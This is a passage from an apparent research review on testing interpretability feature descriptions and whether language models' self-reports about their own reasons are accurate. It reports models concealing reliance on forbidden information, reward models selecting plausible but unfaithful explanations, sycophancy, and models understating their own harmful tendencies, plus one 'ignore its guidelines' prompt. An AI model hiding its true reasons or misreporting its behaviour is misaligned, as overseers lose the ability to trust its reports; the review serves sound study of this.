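If each feature keeps its score when the procedure changes, the ICC is 1. If the lasting differences between features are tiny compared with the changes in each feature's own score, the ICC is near 0, and an estimate of it can even come out slightly negative. van der Ben and colleagues regard values below 0.5 as poor. Each cell gives the result for Pythia-160M, then for Apertus-8B:

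| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample of passages | −0.02, −0.05 | 0.18, 0.07 | 0.35, 0.16 |
| Model that wrote the description | 0.57, 0.44 | 0.75, 0.85 | 0.30, 0.13 |
| Wording of the description | 0.86, 0.93 | 0.82, 0.93 | 0.24, 0.27 |

Simulation scores for individual features barely predicted the same features' scores on a new random sample from the same collection of text. The ten highest-scoring features in one sample overlapped with the ten highest-scoring in another about as much as expected by chance. Rewording a description without changing its meaning also changed its fuzzing score a great deal, which is worrying because the score is supposed to measure whether that meaning is right.

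This instability does not show up in the average scores. Mean detection scores for Pythia stayed between 0.655 and 0.688 across four very different collections of text, including Wikipedia and computer code. Some of the changes in individual features' scores between collections may be legitimate, since a feature that responds to code will be hard to test on Wikipedia. But differences between collections cannot explain the changes between random samples of the same collection.

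For every scoring method, these procedural choices together accounted for more of the variation in scores than the design of the autoencoder did. Anyone who certifies the description of a single feature should therefore score it on several samples of text and report the spread. Consistent scores would not show that the description is accurate, because a clue present in every version of a test produces no variation. Chen makes this point about the study, which van der Ben and colleagues themselves describe as a test of reliability, not validity.

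### Testing the feature without a description

An explanation may score low because the feature has no recognisable pattern or because the model that described it missed the pattern. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, distinguish these cases with a test that needs no description. The evaluator sees five passages, four of which activate the feature, and has to pick the one that does not.

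Guessing would succeed 20% of the time. The researchers took the test themselves on 56 features and averaged 65%, or 78% when the passages came from the top tenth of the feature's activity. About one feature in seven scored below 30%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores for the same features had a rank correlation of 0.85 with the researchers' scores.

Paulo and Belrose treat human judgement as the gold standard. This is not circular for their purpose, because they call a feature interpretable if a person can intuitively tell its activating passages from others. If people succeed at this, it shows that there is something to describe, but not that any particular description is correct.

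The controls still matter because the passages carry marks. Researchers should check how often someone could find the intruder from the marks alone. Randomised models would probably score well too, since the odd one out is easy to spot when the other four passages all have "river" marked.

### Whether a high score predicts control

Many people want descriptions of features so that they can steer a model, which means changing its output by strengthening a feature while the model writes. Strengthening a feature described as "cake", for example, should make the model write about cake. All the scores so far concern when a feature is active, not what it does to the output.

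Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, trained 90 sparse autoencoders on three models and compared their average detection scores with how well their features steered the models. A judge model gave the steered text three ratings from 0 to 2, for whether it expressed the concept, followed the user's instruction and read fluently. The steering score combined these ratings so that a zero on any of them made the whole score zero.

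The two rankings had a Kendall's tau of 0.298, where 1 means identical order and 0 means no relation. If one autoencoder had better descriptions than another, it also steered better about 65% of the time. This connection is real but far too weak to justify using a detection score as evidence of what a feature does.

Wang and colleagues then kept only the features that most changed the model's confidence about its next token, which improved steering considerably. The autoencoders with better descriptions did not gain more from this selection (tau −0.07, with a confidence interval that includes zero). The researchers conclude that the gap between interpretability and usefulness is widest for the most effective features. Their figures do not quite establish this, because they are percentage improvements rather than final steering scores, and an autoencoder that starts from a low score can easily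 show a large percentage gain. The experiment also compared whole autoencoders, so it does not show whether a well-described feature steers better than a badly described one in the same autoencoder.

### The dead salmon

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge the people's emotions. A standard analysis found brain areas whose activity appeared related to the task. A brain scan covers thousands of small regions, and if a researcher tests each one separately at the usual 5% threshold, about 50 out of 1,000 unrelated regions will seem to respond by chance. The neuroscientists had deliberately left out the standard correction for testing many regions.

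*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that research on AI models has the same problem in a more persistent form. It defines a dead salmon as a case in which a full analysis returns an explanation for a system known to contain no relevant mechanism. The paper demonstrates this with a completely randomised version of the language model BERT. An analysis of 300 film-review sentences found parts of the model's activations that correlated with whether a review was positive, although the model had learned nothing about reviews.

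A correction for multiple tests removes that result. It would not remove the ones Heap and colleagues found, because descriptions of randomised models really do predict activations far better than chance. The paper therefore recommends comparing a result with what the same analysis finds in randomised systems, and calculating how surprising the difference is:

p = (1 + number of randomised systems that score at least as high) / (1 + number of randomised systems)

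If a trained model scores higher than all of 20 randomised ones, p is 1/21, or just under 0.05. Which parameters to randomise depends on the claim. Randomising all of them tests whether training made any difference. Keeping the numbers that represent each word and randomising the rest tests whether the result was already present in the words.

The paper's larger proposal is to treat every explanation as a statistical estimate. Researchers should state which questions about the model the explanation is supposed to answer, then measure its average error on them:

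error of an explanation = average distance between the model's actual answers and the answers the explanation implies

An estimate can go wrong in several ways. It may change with the sample, as the scores in van der Ben and colleagues' study did. The best available explanation may still fit badly. Researchers may also measure something other than what they claim to, for instance when they use a detection score as evidence about steering. The most serious problem, according to *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, is non-identifiability, which means that several incompatible explanations fit equally well. Neither more data of the same kind nor a comparison with randomised models will resolve it.

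Suppose an auditor finds a feature in the bank's loan model and has two candidate descriptions, "mentions of income" and "amounts of money". Every activating passage in the test states a salary in dollars, and none of the other passages mentions money. The two descriptions therefore give the same predictions and get the same score. Both can beat every rule that ignores the explanation, then lose that lead when the descriptions are shuffled. Some researchers would prefer the simpler explanation, but the paper points out that this often leaves several candidates, and here both descriptions are three words long.

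The auditor needs passages on which the descriptions disagree. "She has a well-paid job" mentions income without an amount, and "the repair cost $300" gives an amount that is not income. If the feature is active on the second passage but not the first, "mentions of income" is the wrong description, however well it scored before.

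## Testing whether a model's self-reports are about that model

An auditor can take candidate explanations from anywhere, including the model. If the self-report of the bank's model is that it rejected applicants for low income, the auditor can test that explanation by editing the incomes, without having to trust the model. But if the bank offers the self-report as the certificate, as proof that low income was the reason, accepting it requires trusting the model.

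Asking a model the same question again does not justify trusting its self-report. A model that gives the same reason in 95 of 100 conversations is not answering at random, but it could repeat a mistaken reason just as often. If so, another repetition has a likelihood ratio of 1 and is no evidence that the reason is correct. A useful test is one that a consistent but mistaken self-report can fail.

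### What people can report about their own reasons

Psychologists have faced this problem with people. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes an experiment in which women read a long file about an applicant for a job as a crisis counsellor. The researchers varied five facts, including whether the applicant was attractive, had superb academic credentials or had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk. Participants rated how intelligent, likeable, sympathetic and flexible she seemed, then reported how each fact had influenced each rating. Because participants read different versions of the file, the researchers could calculate each fact's actual influence.

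A group of observers who never saw the file answered general questions, such as how knowing that someone was attractive would affect how much they liked her. For the ratings of intelligence, participants' reports correlated at 0.94 with the actual influences, but the observers' guesses did equally well (0.98). For the other three ratings, participants' reports correlated at −0.31, 0.14 and 0.11 with the actual influences, and the observers were about as inaccurate. On all four ratings, the participants' reports closely resembled the observers' guesses (correlations of 0.77 to 0.99).

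Nisbett and Wilson concluded that both groups were relying on shared ideas about what usually influences such judgements. They proposed counting a report as evidence of self-awareness only if it is more accurate than guesses by observers given a general description of the situation. Applied to language models, this criterion tests for privileged access, a model's ability to report facts about itself more accurately than an outsider with the same public evidence.

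Each correlation in the experiment compares averages for only five facts, and a later reanalysis found evidence that participants had some access to their own reasons. Both points weaken the conclusion about people, but the comparison with observers is still the right test.

Ericsson and Simon (1980) gave the main reply in *Verbal Reports as Data*. They argued that people can report reliably on what they are currently attending to, as when they think aloud while solving a problem. Reports become inaccurate when researchers ask about something that people never attended to and so have to infer. If a researcher asks someone whether she broke a problem into smaller goals, a "yes" is weak evidence that she did. If she immediately lists specific goals that fit the other evidence of how she solved it, she probably remembers them. This argument relies on a theory of human short-term memory, so it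 gives no general reason to trust a language model's account of itself.

### Stable answers that fit other models

In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) ran a similar comparison on twelve versions of nine language models. Their nine tests of behaviour covered demographic bias, lying under pressure and sycophancy, among others. In the sycophancy test, a user disputes a model's correct answers in various academic subjects. Blandfort and Pawar measured how often the model gave in on each subject and asked it to predict those rates. The score was the correlation between the predicted and measured rates, so a model would do well if it predicted higher rates for the subjects on which it gave in more often.

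The predictions were highly repeatable, with a reliability of 0.8 to 0.95 between two halves of the repeated answers, but they were mostly wrong. The table shows their average correlations with the measured rates when the models saw only a description of the situation and when they saw the exact test questions.

| Source of the prediction | Description only | Exact questions |
|---|---|---|
| The model, asked about itself | 0.04 | 0.24 |
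| The model, asked about capable AI agents in general | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Average answer of other models, each asked about itself | 0.10 | 0.35 |

More information made the answers better predictors of a model's behaviour, but asking the model about itself did not. The average measured behaviour of the other models (0.53) was a better predictor than any of these answers.

Averaging several models' answers removes some of the noise, which gives the other models an advantage in the last row. A fairer comparison takes one model's answers and checks whose behaviour they fit:

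self-advantage = fit to the model's own behaviour − fit to other models' behaviour

With the exact questions, the difference was 0.02 (0.27 − 0.25). The models were describing AI assistants in general, and each description fit the other models almost as well as the model that gave it.

Such a result would mean little if all models behaved alike, since there would be nothing individual to report. They nearly did on the knowledge test, where they found the same subjects difficult. But in one test of whether AI agents follow a company's policies, Blandfort and Pawar estimate that about 97% of the reliably measurable variation was specific to the individual model.

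When the models were given the exact questions, their self-reports slightly improved on predictions from other models' behaviour (a partial correlation of 0.12), although models could have done this by reading the questions carefully, without any self-knowledge. The most capable models in the study, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5, were not detectably better at describing themselves than smaller ones, but the results are too uncertain to rule out a small advantage.

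The one clear effect of asking about "you" was on the six tests where a high rate is undesirable. On these tests, the models predicted rates 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general. A model's assurance that it would not do something harmful is therefore weak evidence, and an evaluator may get a less biased answer by asking what AI agents in general would do.

The bank's auditor could test the model's stated reasons in the same way. For each rejected application, the auditor would ask the bank's model which single edit would reverse its decision, and ask several other models the same question about the bank's model after showing them the same past decisions. The auditor would then make each edit and check whether the decision changed. If the bank's model and the other models were each right 60% of the time, the bank's model's answers might still be useful predictions,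 but there would be no sign that they drew on information the other models lacked.

### Checking self-descriptions against behaviour

Self-reports might fail because researchers ask models about the wrong things. Many earlier studies used personality questionnaires designed for people. For *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) wrote 300 items about behaviour typical of language models, such as refusing harmless requests or adding disclaimers nobody asked for. Each of the 25 models answered every item 30 times. The answers grouped into five traits, and a model's scores barely changed from one set of runs to another (correlations of at least 0.965).

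Each model also responded five times to each of 20 ordinary prompts. Three judge models rated all 2,500 responses for the same traits, and 151 people rated a sample of 300. People are a suitable standard here because they can judge these traits by reading the response. The table shows correlations across the 25 models.

| Trait | Self-reports and people's ratings | Judge models' and people's ratings |
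|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | 0.18 | 0.59 |
| Deference | −0.10 | 0.25 |
| Guardedness | −0.14 | 0.63 |
| Boldness | 0.10 | 0.55 |
| Verbosity | 0.40 | 0.53 |
| Average | 0.09 | 0.51 |

People's ratings were noisy, but Contreras estimates that accurate self-reports could still have reached correlations of 0.55 to 0.78 with them, depending on the trait. Guardedness, or how cautious a model is, is the most informative case because its human ratings were the most reliable. Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as far less guarded than the average model, while people rated it slightly more guarded. Verbosity is a partial exception, although with only 25 models, even its correlation of 0.40 could be due to chance.

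Question format also mattered. The models' rankings on direct statements were unrelated to their rankings on multiple-choice scenarios about the same tendencies (average correlation −0.07). A model can therefore give very stable answers to one questionnaire and describe itself differently in another.

One result shows how a validation could become circular. For responsiveness, self-reports correlated at 0.53 with the judge models' ratings but only 0.18 with people's ratings of the same behaviour. A developer who checked self-reports only against judge models would have found them fairly convincing. Contreras treats the result as suggestive because it rests on a single comparison with a p-value of 0.04.

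### Changing words that should not matter

Szeider (2026), in *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance*, tested whether self-reports change when only the wording around the model changes. Four models had to submit data to a program that rejected every submission for a new reason. With each action, they had to rate their strain from 1 (at ease) to 7 (maximum distress). They could use a tool that supposedly relieved strain by resetting their internal state, but it only returned a message that the reset was complete. In a control condition, they instead had a tool for checking the system's status.

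The models' ratings fell by an average of 1.17 points immediately after they used the reset tool, although the task was still impossible. Claude Opus 4.5's ratings fell by 1.48 points after the reset tool and did not change after the status check. Models may have used the tools when their ratings were unusually high, in which case the ratings would probably have fallen anyway, but that should have happened after both tools.

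Szeider concludes that all four models failed the test. This is less certain for GPT-5.1, whose ratings were low to begin with and did not fall significantly more after the reset tool than after the status check. In another version, Szeider told the models to ignore such wording and rate only their progress. Ratings still fell in Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4, while Claude Opus 4.5 stopped using the reset tool.

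Szeider considers the objection that the reset tool may have worked like a placebo. A patient who reports less pain after a sugar pill may really be in less pain, and the tool's description may likewise have changed something inside the model that the rating accurately reflected. The experiment cannot rule this out, and philosophers disagree about how anyone could validate such reports even in people. Either way, the ratings were unreliable evidence of progress on the task, because they improved while progress did not.

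Passing the test would not show that a self-report is accurate, since a model that always answered 4 would pass. Failing it is more informative when the report is about something researchers can hold fixed. For example, the bank's auditor could add a remark to the question, saying how carefully the bank considers applicants' savings. If the model then named savings as the reason for decisions it had already made, its answer would depend on the wording of the question.

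### Tracing an answer to the training text

A self-report may be stable because developers trained the model to give it. In *Who Put the I in AI?*, Šekrst (2026) studied statements about consciousness in two families of small models, Pythia and OLMo 2, whose training text is largely public. The phrase "as an AI language model" never occurs in the 383 billion tokens of Pythia's training collection. It occurs 0.28 times per billion tokens in a close stand-in for OLMo 2's initial training text, and about 2,660 times per billion in the much smaller set of example dialogues used to train OLMo 2 to behave as an assistant.

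The finished OLMo 2 model denied being conscious in 23 of 25 answers to a plain question. When the prompt told it to ignore its guidelines and answer plainly, it claimed to be conscious in 19 of 25. When asked to write a diary entry as itself, it described a human life in 24 of 25 attempts, with details such as walking by a river or waking to birdsong.

Šekrst proposes that a self-report is evidence for the state it describes only if "I" refers to the system producing the report and the state helps to produce the report. The people who chose the model's example dialogues and preferred some answers to others could not observe its internal states, so their choices would have taught it to deny being conscious whether or not it was. The same applies to a model trained to claim consciousness, so neither answer is good evidence.

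Tracing a familiar self-description to its source shows that it can be explained without self-knowledge, but does not rule out that an internal state contributes to it. People also learn from others how to talk about their feelings, and their reports can still depend on what they feel. To find out whether a state contributes to a report, researchers have to change the state and see whether the report changes too. The largest model in the tracing study has 1.4 billion parameters, far fewer than leading assistants, and outsiders cannot repeat the analysis on models whose developers keep the training text private.

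### Evidence for privileged access

*Looking Inward* (Binder et al., 2024) reported early evidence that models can have information about themselves that outsiders lack. As Lederman and Mahowald summarise the result in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026), a model predicted its own behaviour more accurately than a second model trained on records of that behaviour. The second model corresponds to Nisbett and Wilson's observers.

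Blandfort and Pawar object that the second model had only a limited number of examples to learn from, which makes it a weak competitor. The two studies also differ in that Binder and colleagues asked models to predict properties of their response to a single prompt, while Blandfort and Pawar asked about rates across many situations. A model may be able to predict its response to a prompt because reading the prompt triggers much of the computation that would produce the response. That would not mean the model has any record of how it generally behaves.

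More direct evidence comes from concept injection, in which researchers add a representation of a concept to a model's activations and test whether the model reports it. To represent bread, for example, Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, recorded a Claude model's activations as it prepared to respond to "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average activations for the same request about other words. Lindsey then told the model that researchers might inject thoughts and asked whether it detected one. In some trials, Lindsey added the difference to the model's activations while it answered.

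The researcher decides whether to inject a concept and which one, so every report has a right answer. Lindsey counted a trial as a success only if the model reported an injection before mentioning the concept, and then named the concept correctly. Otherwise the model could have inferred the concept from its own output. At the most effective injection strength and stage of processing, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials. In 100 trials without an injection, it never reported one. That result is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 3%, so the likelihood ratio of a successful report is probably at least 7.

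Lederman and Mahowald repeated the experiment with two of the largest open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) examines a smaller open model, Gemma3-27B, and *Did I See It or Think It?* (2026) extends the test to models that also process images, such as Qwen3-VL-8B.

| Model | Reported an injection when there was one | Reported an injection when there was none | Named the concept correctly |
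|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | at least 20% | 0 of 100 trials | about 20% |
| Qwen3-235B | up to 54% | 0 of 30 trials | up to 14% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | up to 32% | 0 of 50 trials | up to 13% |
| Gemma3-27B | 11% | 0% | 5% |
| Gemma3-27B, tendency to refuse removed | 64% | 7% | 24% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 61% | 0% | 3% |

Before its training as an assistant, Gemma3-27B reported an injection in about 40% of trials that had one and 42% of trials that did not, so the first figure is not evidence that it could detect injections.

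A low false-alarm rate does not rule out the possibility that an injection simply makes a model more likely to answer "yes". Lindsey found that injections did not make Claude Opus 4.1 answer "yes" more often to unrelated questions whose correct answer was "no". But *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) found that a general shift towards "yes" explained the whole effect in the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B.

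Lederman and Mahowald's results lie between the two. At many stages of processing, injections made Qwen3-235B as likely to say that *another* model had received one as to say that it had itself. Even at one of the better settings, in 29% of trials it claimed to feel as though it had hands. It reported injections more often than that, so the inclination to say "yes" probably explains only part of the result. Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, avoided the problem by injecting a concept at one of ten positions in the text and asking the model which one. Models could sometimes identify the position, which a general inclination to say "yes" would not explain.

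Models were much worse at naming an injected concept than at noticing the injection. When Qwen3-235B named the wrong concept, it said "apple" 75% of the time. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that something unusual has happened and then guess what it was. A model may also name the concept correctly without introspection, because adding the concept of bread to its activations makes it more likely to write "bread". Qwen3-VL-8B named the concept in 3.3% of trials when asked about injected thoughts, but in 8.7% when asked only for the first word that came to mind.

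A model's failure to report an injection is weak evidence that none took place. In *Latent Introspection* (2026), injections made almost no difference to a model's answers under the standard prompt. When the prompt included a document explaining how a model might detect an earlier injection, the model identified 39.9% of them, with a false-alarm rate of 0.8%. Removing Gemma3-27B's tendency to refuse requests also raised its detection rate from 11% to 64%. In the loan example, the model's failure to mention the postcode would likewise be weak evidence that the postcode played no part.

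In the experiment that comes closest to asking a model for its reasons, Lindsey inserted the word "bread" into Claude Opus 4.1's response, where it made no sense, and asked whether the model had meant to say it. The model usually called it an accident. When Lindsey also injected the concept of bread into the model's activations from before the word appeared, the model accepted the word as intentional. Its answer therefore depended on those earlier activations, which someone reading the conversation could not see. The model was still wrong to accept the word as intentional, because Lindsey had inserted it.

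## Training a model to explain itself

Most of the self-reports discussed so far came from models that nobody had trained to report on themselves accurately, but developers can try to train models to do this. In the loan example, the bank would run an application through the model twice, with two different postcodes, and record whether the decision changed. It would then ask the model whether the postcode affects its decision on that application, and reward the model if the answer matches the record. After thousands of cases, the model may learn to report the postcode's effect correctly.

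An experiment supplies the right answer in this loop, so the bank does not have to trust a rater or the model. Developers more often reward explanations that a judge finds convincing.

### Rewarding what a judge approves

A reward model scores responses in place of a person, and developers train language models to produce responses that score highly. The reward model normally receives only the request and the response. *Truthful or Fabricated?* (Ferreira, Aziz and Titov, 2025) tested how this affects explanations. In one task, Llama 3.1 8B had to choose "his" or "her" for a sentence about a toolmaker's service, explain its choice, and avoid stereotypes about professions. To measure how much the profession affected the choice, the researchers replaced "toolmaker" with "person" and compared how often the model chose the stereotypical pronoun.

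They then had the model write 16 responses to each question and kept the one with the highest reward. Compared with taking a single response, this raised the profession's effect from 7.6 to 20.9 percentage points, but the share of explanations that acknowledged the profession rose only from 23.3% to 30.3%. In a second task, the prompt contained the solution to a maths problem and an instruction not to use it. Selecting by reward raised accuracy from 75.2% to 93.6%, while acknowledgements fell from 2.7% to 1.7%. The solution's measured effect did not grow, so the reward model was also selecting better answers in general. When the researchers trained the model on the reward model's preferences, reliance on the forbidden information grew in seven of eight comparisons, while disclosure grew less or fell.

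*Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, calls this preference for plausible over faithful explanations "faithfulness bias". If a developer offered the reward model's high scores as a certificate, the certification would be circular, because the explanations had been trained to earn those scores. Ferreira and colleagues reduced the problem by giving the reward model the result of the experiment as well as the text, so it could penalise an explanation that hid a measured influence.

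### Rewarding agreement with an experiment

Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026), in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, directly rewarded a model for explanations that matched the result of an experiment. They inserted a random word or someone's opinion, such as "My teacher believes the answer is A", into a multiple-choice question and checked whether the model's answer changed. The model earned a reward of 1 if its explanation mentioned the inserted text when the answer changed, or left it out when the answer stayed the same, and 0 otherwise. In one example, Jordan stays late to finish a colleague's report, and the model says this was to be helpful. If adding "secretly" before "stays late" changes the model's answer to taking credit, its explanation should mention "secretly".

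The study's score, Phi-CCT, is the correlation between whether an insertion changed the answer and whether the explanation mentioned it:

φ = (ad − bc) / √[(a + b)(c + d)(a + c)(b + d)]

Here a is the number of influential insertions the model mentioned, b the number of influential ones it left out, c the number of harmless ones it mentioned, and d the number of harmless ones it left out. Suppose 50 of 100 insertions change the answer, and the model mentions 40 of these and 10 of the others. The score is (1,600 − 100) / 2,500, or 0.6. A model that mentions every insertion, or none, gets no credit.

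| Model and type of insertion | Before training | After training | After training, on unfamiliar datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, random words | 0.048 | 0.536 | 0.070 |
| Qwen3-8B, random words | 0.210 | 0.404 | 0.093 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, opinions | 0.038 | 0.664 | 0.246 |
| Qwen3-8B, opinions | 0.058 | 0.607 | 0.691 |

The best score on new questions from the training datasets was 0.664. If the model mentioned half the insertions, that score would mean that mention and influence matched in about 83% of cases. Only one of the four scores on other datasets is high, although Cheah and colleagues describe generalisation to them as consistent. Transfer between random words and opinions was weaker still, at 0.178 at best, and the study's text and results table are inconsistent about which type the model had trained on.

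The reward is also a weaker test than an auditor would want, because software only checks whether the inserted word appears in the explanation. In one question, inserting "tutorially" into an answer option changed Llama's answer. The trained model's explanation received the full reward for the statement that Remy would not worry about giving directions in a "tutorially fashion". The explanation did not mention that the word had affected the answer, and the rest of it contradicted the option the model had chosen.

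Detecting an influence and disclosing it were also separate skills. When the researchers instead trained models to judge, yes or no, whether an insertion had changed their answer, the models improved at this but still did not mention the influence in their explanations.

### An answer key that moves

The correct explanation of a decision, unlike the answer to a maths problem, depends on which model produced it. In *Introspective Coupling*, Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) measured how hints affected two models of similar size, Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B. The correct explanations for the two models agreed on only 53% of the examples. Developers therefore cannot write one set of correct explanations for all models.

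Even an answer key made for one model can go out of date, because training the model to explain its behaviour also changes that behaviour. Cheah and colleagues measured only once, before training, which insertions influenced the model's decisions, and they acknowledge that those decisions may since have drifted towards the labels from that measurement. If so, the score would rise without any improvement in disclosure. They also describe their final evaluation inconsistently, in one place as using the trained model's decisions and in another as using the original model's.

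Blandfort and Pawar call this a fixed-point problem. They trained four models on records of the models' own readiness to agree (acquiescence), then measured that behaviour again. Qwen2.5-72B's predictions correlated more strongly with its old behaviour (0.95) than with its new behaviour (0.85). Llama-3.3-70B's behaviour changed most, and its predictions correlated more strongly with its new behaviour (0.93) than with its old behaviour (0.74), although the researchers say its predictions still partly described its old behaviour. For the other two models, the two correlations were almost the same.

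### Whether explanations follow the change

Developers could repeat the experiments throughout training, but this would be expensive. Guo and colleagues found that it may not always be necessary. They asked Qwen3-8B how its answer would change if someone removed a particular cue from the input, and trained it on the correct answers for the original model. The cues were hints in multiple-choice questions, the framing of a story that called for a moral judgement, and statements about who was making a request that the model might refuse. A second part of the training objective restrained changes in behaviour:

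training loss = error in the explanations + λ × change in behaviour from the original model

The restraint reduced the drift but did not stop it. Suppose the original model answered A with a hint and B without it. The correct explanation was then that removing the hint would change the answer to B. If the trained model answers B either way, the correct explanation is now that removing the hint would change nothing. On test questions where the old and new explanations differed, the trained model's explanation favoured its current behaviour in 79% of cases for hints, 82% for moral judgements and 63% for refusals. It did so although the researchers had never given it explanations based on that behaviour, a result they call introspective coupling.

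Without the restraint, the effect reversed and explanations fitted the original model better. In a further experiment on hints, the researchers corrupted some of the training explanations. Coupling appeared when at least 70% of the explanations fitted the model's current behaviour, and explanation accuracy collapsed at 60% or below. Training Qwen entirely on Llama's explanations also produced coupling, but accuracy fell from 88% to 69%.

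The model's new behaviour might have been easier to explain. To test this, Guo and colleagues trained a fresh copy of the original Qwen on the changed model's behaviour and explanations. The copy explained the changed model correctly in 78.5% of cases, compared with about 88% for the changed model itself. The gap is evidence of privileged access, though the copy was an imperfect outsider because its explanations had also shifted towards its own behaviour.

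The researchers then trained a model to answer nonsense questions, such as which label a made-up scheme gives to an imaginary crystal, without training it to explain those answers. It still explained the effect of hints correctly on 90.5% of these questions, and on 79.8% of nonsense questions it had never seen. Explanations also changed to match new behaviour caused by other training, including training on warm, empathetic conversations that can make models more sycophantic.

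These results are encouraging, but the question always names the cue, so a bank could ask such a model about the postcode only if someone already suspected that it mattered. The researchers also trained and tested each model on a single type of task, and they can't fully explain when coupling occurs. They expected it to require training explanations that stay close to the model's current behaviour, but very fast training moved the behaviour much further and widened the gap in favour of current behaviour.

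### Do the report and the behaviour share a cause?

A model's report about itself can be accurate without depending on the fact it describes. Lindsey gives the example of a model that correctly calls itself a transformer, a type of neural network, because developers trained it to say so. Comparing reports with behaviour would not distinguish such a model from one whose report depends on its internal state. Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, looked for this difference inside the model.

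They trained Qwen3-32B to make choices for 100 fictional characters. Gregor Samsa, for instance, chose between washing machines according to random weights for noise, price and three other attributes. The training data contained only the choices. In separate conversations, they asked the model how heavily it weighted each attribute and compared its answers with the weights they inferred from its choices.

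| Point in training | Choices and intended weights | Reports and weights inferred from choices |
|---|---|---|
| Step 1,000 | 0.82 | 0.25 |
| Step 3,000 | 0.92 | 0.83 |

The figures are correlations. Accurate reports appeared well after accurate choices, although the researchers never trained the model to report. In Gemma-4 models, by contrast, reports either improved along with the choices or stayed poor. When the researchers let Qwen reason before answering, its reports remained comparatively accurate throughout training, so the model may have had the information early in training but needed extra steps to use it.

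Atkinson and colleagues then built 32 pairs of models to test whether accurate reports share an internal cause with the choices. The measurement works as follows:

1. Freeze the early and late versions of Qwen and add a small trainable component, called an adapter, to each. Train both adapters on the same choices by a new character. In the pairs the researchers kept, both models chose well, but only the one built on the late version reported accurately.
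2. Turn the adapter up gradually from zero to full strength while the model makes choices, and estimate how much each part of the adapter contributes to the change in output.
3. Do the same while the model reports its weights.
4. Compare the two lists of contributions.

The comparison uses cosine similarity, where cᵢ is part i's contribution to choices and rᵢ its contribution to reports:

similarity = Σcᵢrᵢ / √(Σcᵢ² × Σrᵢ²)

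If three parts contribute 4, 2 and 0 to choices and 2, 1 and 0 to reports, the similarity is 1, because both tasks use the same parts in the same proportions. If the reports depend only on the third part, the similarity is 0. The average similarity was 0.34 for models with accurate reports and 0.08 for the others, a difference of 0.26 with a 95% confidence interval of 0.16 to 0.36.

The contributions are estimates, so the researchers also switched on only the parts that mattered most for one task and tested the model on the other. Models with accurate reports needed 8 to 12 times fewer parts to recover the same share of the adapter's effect.

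The test is blind in that nobody has to read or understand the reports. It adds evidence, which matching outputs cannot provide, that a report depends on what drives the behaviour. But a report that shares a cause with the behaviour can still be inaccurate, because a model could draw on the right information and report it with the wrong sign.

The scores of the two groups also overlap, so the measure cannot certify an individual model. Every accurate model was built on the late version of Qwen and every inaccurate one on the early version, so the difference in similarity could come from something else that changed between those versions. Within the early version, characters with more accurate reports had slightly higher similarity, but the correlation was only 0.20, with a confidence interval that barely excludes zero.

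### From checkable to uncheckable questions

Measured behaviour can provide training answers only for questions that an experiment can settle. Perez and Long (2023), in *Towards Evaluating AI Systems for Moral Status Using Self-Reports*, proposed using such questions to make models' other answers more trustworthy. Developers would train a model on questions with known answers, such as how it would respond to a given prompt or which part of the input most influenced its answer, and hold back whole categories as a test. If the model did well on the test, researchers would ask it whether it has desires, feels pain or is conscious. Perez and Long were not confident that this would work, and proposed many checks.

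The inference can fail at the start if the model answers the checkable questions without using information about itself, for example by relying on what it has read about similar models. Perez and Long suggest training a control model on similar questions that are not about itself, such as the average accuracy on a maths exam instead of its own accuracy. Researchers would then compare how likely each model is to claim a state such as pain. If the model trained on questions about itself made the claim in 30% of answers and the control in 10%, that training would have tripled the rate. The increase alone would not show that the claim is true, because the training could also make a model more willing to talk as if it had an inner life.

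The skill may also not extend to new kinds of questions. Blandfort and Pawar trained Llama-3.3-70B to predict properties of its response to a single prompt, and its accuracy on new categories rose from 45.8% to 73.6%. But its ability to report how often it behaves in certain ways across situations barely changed (the correlation was 0.18 before training and 0.19 after).

Other evidence is more favourable. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) reports that Dillon Plunkett and colleagues gave two models random preferences, then trained them to report those preferences accurately. The models also became better at reporting preferences they already had, in areas the training had not covered. The correlation between reported and actual preferences rose from 0.46 to 0.71 in one model and from 0.40 to 0.70 in the other. *Introspection Adapters* (2026) trained models to report learned behaviours, using a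 much more varied set than an earlier method, and found that the skill generalised much more broadly. The paper leaves open whether the models have privileged access.

All these experiments test transfer from one kind of checkable question to another, because researchers cannot score an answer they cannot check. A model that reports honestly on checkable matters but repeats claims about consciousness from its training text would pass every test with known answers, just as a model that reports honestly on everything would. Perez and Long propose removing text about consciousness from the training data and neither rewarding nor penalising the model's claims about it. They acknowledge that filtering would be incomplete and might leave the model unable to discuss the subject. Even with filtering, it would remain uncertain whether words such as "pain" describe anything in the model.

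Training might create the state researchers want to detect. If developers reward a model for telling the truth and for saying that it has a certain preference, it can do both only by acquiring the preference. Its claim might then be true of the trained model but be weak evidence about the original. Perez and Long point out that a denial would be more informative, because the training could only have made the preference more likely.

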